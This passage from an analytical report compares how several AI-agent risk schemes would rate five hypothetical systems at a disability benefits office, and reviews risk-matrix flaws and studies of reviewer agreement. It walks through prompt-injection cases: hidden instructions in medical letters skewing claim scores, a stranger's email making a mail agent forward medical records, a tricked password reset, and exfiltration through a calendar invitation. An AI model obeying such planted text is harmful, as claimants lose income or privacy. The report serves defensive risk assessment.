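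IMDA separates factors that affect how much harm an agent could do from those that affect how likely the harm is:

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Reads only public information | Reads customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Uses internal or sandboxed tools | Sends data to outside services |
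| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database | Changes a database |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reads pages that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
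| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Built and run in-house | Run by a vendor that reveals little about it |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working through steps in order | Several agents making decisions together |

The office agent is high-risk on all five impact factors, regardless of how its provider advertises it. A tool that only ranks CVs for a recruiter is less risky on most of them because it cannot send, delete or pay for anything, but it is still high-risk under the EU Act.

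These factors should help different engineers notice the same dangers. For more complicated agents, IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, taint tracing would show a reviewer that text from a low-risk tool could reach an agent that can approve payments.

IMDA does not say how to combine the factors. It asks organisations to weigh the risk against the benefits, limit the agent's tools and data, and then decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. IMDA warns that "not all use cases are suitable for agents" and that ordinary software with fixed steps may sometimes be better. But no combination of factors rules out using an agent, so two companies could rate all ten factors the same and still make different decisions because one expects to save more money.

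The closest thing to a prohibition is IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released with limited security controls. IMDA advises organisations to avoid deploying it "as-is" in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. A company that has tightened the default settings could argue that this advice no longer applies.

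### Sorting IT requests into tiers

Companies that use the framework still have to develop their own scales. The drug maker MSD sorts AI systems into five levels by how much agency they have, and reviews those at higher levels more strictly. By default, it also restricts agents built into other companies' software to working within that software, and an engineer can test this limit.

Dayos, a Singapore automation company, instead sorts tasks. It uses an agent to handle internal IT requests, and scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then created three tiers:

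| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act after the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, then act if an engineer approves |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

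Tier 3 is a genuine bar, but Dayos set it for itself and will reconsider it as safeguards improve.

The tiers work best when the most severe mistakes are also the hardest to undo. A password reset is easy to undo but can still cause severe harm. If an attacker tricked the agent into resetting the finance director's password and sending him the new one, staff could quickly reset it again, but they could not undo the harm if he had already read her email. A reviewer would choose tier 1 if they considered only the reset, but might choose tier 3 if they considered the access the new password gave. User confirmation would not help if the attacker had opened the request himself.

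Access requests are even harder to place. Dayos puts them in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, but granting someone access to a folder usually means modifying their permissions. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether the agent may complete the same request without an engineer or must leave it alone.

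## The same five systems judged under each scheme

Judging the same systems under every scheme gives a better idea of how often conflicts like the one between the EU and Singapore arise, and why.

Suppose a government office that pays disability benefits runs five systems, each built on a language model. The office is a federal agency for the purposes of the US rules and a public authority in an EU country for the purposes of the AI Act. Nobody approves the systems' actions in advance.

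- The mail summariser can search one employee's mailbox, which contains claimants' medical letters and messages from strangers. It displays summaries as plain text and cannot send anything out.
- The mail agent has the same access but also answers routine messages, so it can write to any address.
- The coding agent fixes faults in the website where people claim benefits. It reads fault reports from the public and has an administrator's credentials for the live system. It could therefore delete the claims database, although its work never requires that.
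- The benefits model reads applicants' documents and gives each claim a score. It has no tools. Officers make the decisions but usually follow the score.
- The public chatbot answers questions about forms and opening hours from the office's published web pages. It has no tools and no private data.

### Forty verdicts

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a verdict that required judgement. The other verdicts follow from each scheme's wording and the facts above. CVSS is missing because it scores individual flaws, and the ETSI standard is missing because it sets no level of severity.

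| Scheme | Mail summariser | Mail agent | Coding agent | Benefits model | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C | Probably acceptable† | Breaks the privilege rule | Breaks the privilege rule | Could go either way† | Probably acceptable† |
| Five Eyes rule | Probably not allowed† | Probably not allowed† | Not allowed | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| OWASP | Nothing excessive | A person should approve each email† | Excessive permissions | Nothing excessive | Nothing excessive |
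| Meta | Can run alone | Needs supervision | Needs supervision | Can run alone | Can run alone |
| Vought | Probably not high-impact† | Could go either way† | Probably high-impact† | Presumed high-impact | Probably not high-impact† |
| FIPS 199 | Moderate† | Moderate† | High† | Moderate† | Low† |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk† | High-risk | Must disclose that it is AI |
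| IMDA | Lower impact, except for its data† | Higher impact† | Higher impact† | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Nineteen of the forty verdicts are judgements. The facts above are enough to determine all three of Meta's properties, so none of its verdicts are among the nineteen. All five FIPS 199 levels are judgements because somebody has to decide how bad a loss would be. The coding agent's level is the easiest to defend, since losing the claims database would stop the office's main work.

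The chatbot should be easy for reviewers to judge because no scheme restricts it. A user who injects a prompt into it gets a false answer on their own screen. The coding agent is nearly as easy to judge, because only the AI Act treats it leniently.

The mail summariser is harder to judge. Under Meta's rule it can run unsupervised, because it cannot send anything out. Under the Five Eyes rule it probably cannot run at all, because searching medical letters is a sensitive task, although the examples from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a looser reading.

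The summariser could also do harm by leaving something out, such as a claimant's request for more time, because the employee might then close the claim. Vought's account of AI risk includes AI that "silently declines to take an action", which would cover this omission. But a mailbox summary is seldom a principal basis for a decision, so the high-impact label would probably not apply.

### The benefits model and the mail agent

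The benefits model can't send or delete anything or make payments, but a prompt injection could still do serious harm. An applicant could hide a sentence in a medical letter telling the model to give the claim the highest score. If the officer follows the score, the office pays a claim it should have refused. Someone with a grudge who supplied a supporting letter could hide an instruction to give the lowest score, and a disabled person would lose income if the officer followed it.

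Both governments' rules cover this system. Vought presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical benefits is high-impact. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The provider could not claim the exemption for minor tasks, because the model profiles people by evaluating their health.

OWASP's and Meta's methods place no restrictions on the benefits model, because the harm comes from an officer's decision, not a tool. A reviewer who used only those methods would require supervision for an agent that adds appointments to a calendar but not for the benefits model.

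The mail agent, by contrast, fails Meta's rule and David C's because one email from a stranger could make it forward the medical letters. It falls outside the EU's high-risk tier because its purpose is correspondence. Under US policy, a reviewer could argue for including it because of the claimants' privacy, but the case is weaker than for an agent that can reach files marked as sensitive.

An office that relied on only one approach would miss one of these systems. It needs to know both what an attacker could make a system do and what people will do because of the system's output.

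### Four causes of disagreement

The schemes differ in what they judge, whether they count likelihood, how they treat human approval and what they measure harm against.

| Scheme | What it judges | Likelihood | Human approval | Harm measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C | A system | Counts | Could lower the remaining risk | The owner's tolerance |
| Five Eyes rule | Tasks and actions | Counts | Required for high-impact actions, but may not make a task low-risk | No stated scale |
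| OWASP | Tools and permissions | Does not count | Cures excessive autonomy | The task's needs |
| Meta | Abilities in one session | Counts only through trust in the inputs | Allows a third property | No scale of harm |
| Vought | The use of an output | Plays little part in the label | Does not remove the label by itself | Listed interests |
| FIPS 199 | Information and systems | Does not count | Makes no difference | Harm to the organisation and individuals |
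| CVSS | A flaw | Counts as ease of attack | Can lower the score | Losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose | Plays little part in the tier | Makes no difference by itself | Listed uses |
| IMDA | An agent's planned use | Counts | Not among the ten factors | Expected benefits |

Reviewers who agree on the facts can reach different verdicts if they draw the system's boundary differently. Suppose the office connects the benefits model to software that automatically pays any claim scoring above 80. The model still has no tools, so a reviewer who examines it alone counts two of Meta's properties, while one who includes the payment software counts three because a hidden sentence can now trigger a payment. Vought's label is the same either way, since the score decides the claim in both arrangements.

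Schemes that count likelihood can reflect better defences, but their verdicts go out of date whenever models or attackers improve. If a new model cut the success rate of injections against the mail agent to a tenth of its current level, an owner following David C might accept a system they had previously refused. Under Meta's rule the agent would still need supervision, and its FIPS 199 level would still be moderate. Counting likelihood also means that two reviewers who trust different test results may disagree, even if they expect the same harm.

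The schemes differ more on human approval. Requiring an employee to approve every email the mail agent wrote would satisfy both OWASP and Meta, but it wouldn't change the FIPS 199 level or the EU tier. Under US policy, the result could depend on whether the employee checked each message. Given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, a scheme that accepts any approval step probably overestimates the protection it provides.

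Measuring harm against the task's needs can also hide a danger. If the office removed the coding agent's power to delete the claims database, OWASP's objection to its permissions would disappear. But the agent could still publish a faulty page that stopped everyone from claiming, so a reviewer could reasonably keep the FIPS 199 level at high. IMDA compares harm with expected benefits, so an overstretched office might accept an agent that a quieter one would refuse.

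### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix, which combines likelihood and severity ratings into one result, may not settle these conflicts reliably. Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the kind of case he had in mind. Score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, call scores above 0.5 high, and define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. The matrix gives a high rating if both scores are high, a medium rating if only one is, and a low rating if neither is. Suppose that worse harms are rarer, so that the two scores always add up to 0.75. Two possible attacks on the mail agent might then look like this:

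| Result of the attack | Severity | Likelihood | Matrix rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forwards the medical letters | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| The agent sends claimants false appointment times | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |

The matrix ranks the leak higher, although its risk is only a quarter as large. The same error occurs with other numbers on the same line, where every medium risk is below 0.125 and every low risk is between 0.125 and about 0.141. The matrix therefore puts every pair of a medium and a low risk in the wrong order. Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless" because tossing a coin would get about half of these pairs right.

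Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells another of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. A fuel leak of 10 pounds once a week would get a high rating, while a leak of one ounce five times an hour would arguably get a medium one, even though it adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Rating scales for agents can have a similar fault. On the scale in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), a "likely" mild outcome and a "possible" severe one both score 1. An 80% chance of losing $100 and a 5% chance of losing $1 million could therefore get the same score, although the expected losses are $80 and $50,000.

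Cox argues that nobody can objectively rate severity for the matrix when the consequences are uncertain, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. Stolen medical letters might sit unread in the attacker's inbox, or the attacker might use them for blackmail. One reviewer might rate the typical outcome and another the worst, and they would have the same disagreement under FIPS 199.

### Replies to Cox

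Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It failed only after the researchers added four cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that decision-makers can use a matrix but should not rely on it alone.

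Their real data did confirm another of Cox's complaints, because some risks in the low category were a thousand times larger than others. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) reports a gap of almost the same size between IT security risks with equal scores.

Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but uses probability forecasts, which it scores against what later happened. This works for rainfall in Sydney, one of its examples, because there is plenty of rainfall data to score against. A single office's mail agent will probably have too few known attacks to score forecasts this way.

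Cox also set out three requirements for a more consistent matrix, which Eight to Late explains in *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). Every risk rated high must be greater than every risk rated low. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk from low to high without passing through medium. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the extremes.

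Only one three-by-three matrix meets these requirements. It gives a high rating when likelihood and severity are both at the top level, a low rating when either is at the bottom level, and a medium rating otherwise. Many published matrices do not meet the requirements. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, describes a review in which most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently.

Even the consistent matrix is a poor guide to which permissions are dangerous. If the office thought a successful injection very unlikely, the matrix would rate the coding agent's power to delete the claims database as low-risk, however bad the result. The ranking errors Cox identifies are errors only if risk means likelihood multiplied by severity. A manager who refuses to accept any real chance of losing the database is using a different rule, and she might prefer the faulty matrix's ranking of the leaked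 letters above the false appointments.

### How often people agree about agents' actions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured agreement about what agents do. Most report kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The studies used their own labels, not the official schemes, so they are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers would apply those schemes.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students read 156 scenarios and decide whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on the choice among all four responses. The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios, about half. The scenarios involved everyday tasks such as moving files and editing calendars, and many depended on a single detail, such as whether a deleted picture could be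 recovered from a Trash folder.

People using the same rubric can still disagree. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used one rubric to decide which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They chose 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action appeared on all three lists. Kappa for the three pairs of annotators ranged from 0.35 down to −0.18, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

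People seem to agree more easily on whether something is dangerous than on what to do about it. In *SEAM* (2026), two annotators judged 108 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.90 on whether a task would put someone at risk, but only 0.32 on how to respond. Neither annotator would carry out a harmful task as asked, but they differed over whether to refuse or to stop and ask. Similarly, an office's reviewers could agree that the mail agent is dangerous but disagree over whether to remove its sending tool or have an employee approve each message.

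Some of the better results may overstate how well security teams would agree, because a team can't leave out systems that are hard to classify. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.74 for labels on agents' thoughts and actions, but it excluded eight samples that were ambiguous or had several defensible labels.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that repeated human labels matched exactly 91.5% of the time on a four-point scale of how risky an agent's tool calls were. That percentage isn't adjusted for chance agreement. Two people who each labelled a random 95% of calls safe would agree about 90% of the time. Counting labels one point apart as agreement raises the figure only to 91.7%, so labels that didn't match were nearly always at least two points apart.

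Raters can disagree even about reversibility. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compiled a register of 536 software tools and rated on a five-level scale how fully someone could undo each tool's effects. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help. Of these ratings, only 75 matched the register, and 67 were higher. This was not an independent test, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches. But some of the differences came from questions that would be difficult for any reviewer, such as whether an outsider might already have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it.

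AI judges can agree more closely than people do. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded agents' actions on a seven-level scale by whether the agent could undo them, whether they affected other people and whether they gave anyone new access. Three models from different companies reached an alpha of 0.91, but part of their agreement came from a shared mistake. All three underrated every chain of worsening actions, such as stealing a file and then deleting it, because they graded only the worst single step.

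The scale also grades the kind of harm, not its amount. Sending one harmless letter to an attacker and wiping the whole claims database would both reach level 4, because both affect someone besides the user.

### Whether one scheme is enough

Reviewers could probably apply Meta's rule consistently to agents, and the EU's tiers to systems whose providers describe their purpose clearly. They can apply FIPS 199 almost as consistently if an agency has already rated its information. They are least likely to reach consistent verdicts under the open-ended schemes, such as David C's and the Five Eyes rule.

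However, a rule can produce consistent answers by ignoring important differences between cases. Banning every agent, for example, would produce perfect agreement. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that requires permission whenever certain risky words appear. It matched the students' majority choice on 69.1% of scenarios, better than eight of the ten AI models tested. But its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the agent could undo the action.

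Meta's rule is much better than that, but the benefits model passes it, and the mail agent and the coding agent get the same result. An office could use the rule to find agents that need supervision. The office would still need a rating of its data and systems to decide which agents to ban, and a test like Vought's to find models whose output people rely on.

### Listing the actions

Naming the actions that need approval is one way to improve agreement. *Magentic-UI* (2025) does this for a web-browsing agent. Its list includes submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase, but not typing a non-sensitive search query. Two reviewers using this list would both require approval before the mail agent sent anything. Pochampally found that explicit rules help models too, since the three models he tested on written policies followed them with at least 97% accuracy.

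A list can miss an action that does the same damage in a different way. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed an agent's email tool. The agent then invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the attacker's content in the invitation. A reviewer who checked only for an email tool would have concluded that the agent could not send data out.

Rules about an action's features can cover more cases, but they can conflict. The rubric in *AgentTrust* (2026) raises the risk level for actions that nobody can undo, that reach beyond the project's own files, or that involve passwords and keys. It can't settle some cases, such as an action that reaches beyond those files but is easy to reverse.

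Lists also take up users' time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent to estimate how often different rules would interrupt it. Under a rule that treated reading as safe and writing as risky, the agent would have requested approval 1,895 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and the harmful action would have been stopped in 18 of 29 attacks. A stricter rule, which also treated opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, would have stopped all 29 and added only nine requests to the harmless runs. The added protection is worth nine more requests, though the recordings came from one older model and users would still face about 1.6 requests per harmless run.

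### Presumptions with written exceptions

A presumption allows exceptions in cases that a list would misclassify. The office could presume that any agent with all three of Meta's properties is too dangerous to run unsupervised, and require an owner who disagrees to explain why before launch. Another reviewer could then challenge those reasons without having to guess them. Vought already requires such explanations for presumed uses, and extending this approach to permissions would cover the mail agent.

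The trigger should be something an engineer can test, such as whether an agent can send email. Whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision is easier to dispute.

Exceptions take time to write and more time to check. If nobody checks them, owners have little reason to write more than a sentence or two, and the short justifications in the US inventories suggest that some owners will write no more than that. A strong presumption may also discourage useful systems, because a cautious manager may abandon a project rather than sign an exception.

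### Loss limits

A limit in money or time replaces words such as "significant" with a figure. For repeated actions, reviewers can estimate the greatest loss by multiplying three numbers:

loss per action × actions per hour × hours until staff stop the system

Suppose the software connected to the benefits model can pay up to 40 claims an hour, at up to $1,500 each, and staff check it every eight hours. An attacker could cause a loss of up to $480,000 between checks. If the office's limit is $100,000, the system fails. Capping it at eight payments an hour would reduce the possible loss to $96,000, and the system would pass. Two reviewers who disagree about the result can check each number to find where they differ.

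For the coding agent, the office might set a time limit, such as restoring the claims website within a day. It would also need a limit on lost work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, undoing an agent's change restored a database exactly to its earlier state but erased a row that someone had added since. In the office's database, that row could be a new claim.

Loss limits are much less useful for harms without a natural price, such as the exposure of a diagnosis. The office could invent a price, but reviewers would then argue about the price instead. The estimate also assumes that staff will notice the attack when they check, but they may miss it if the fraudulent payments look ordinary. The limit has to cover claimants' losses as well as the office's.

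### Shared worked examples

Security agencies could publish descriptions of real systems with a verdict and reasons for each. There is some evidence that preparing assessors this way works. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 among experts who marked the harmful steps in agents' work, and attributes this agreement to clear guidelines, training and calibration. Annotators for *WebGuard* (2025) also trained on examples of each risk level before labelling nearly 5,000 website actions.

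Preparing reviewers this well takes a lot of work. The annotation for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* took more than 200 hours, and the *WebGuard* annotators stayed in close contact with the researchers. A national agency can do this work for thousands of organisations, but it would have to update the examples as products changed. Companies might also copy the wording of an approved example to describe a system with wider permissions.

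The most useful examples would be close to the threshold, such as an email agent that can send messages only to colleagues. Agencies would find these cases the hardest to agree on and the most embarrassing to get wrong.

An organisation can find its own borderline cases by having two people rate each system separately. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar process with three AI raters and a five-level scale, in which a person reviews any tool whose ratings are at least two levels apart. That saves work when the aim is a rough ranking, but with a severity threshold, a one-level gap can change the decision. If the organisation bans tools at level 4 and above, its reviewers should discuss any tool that one rates 3 and the other rates 4.
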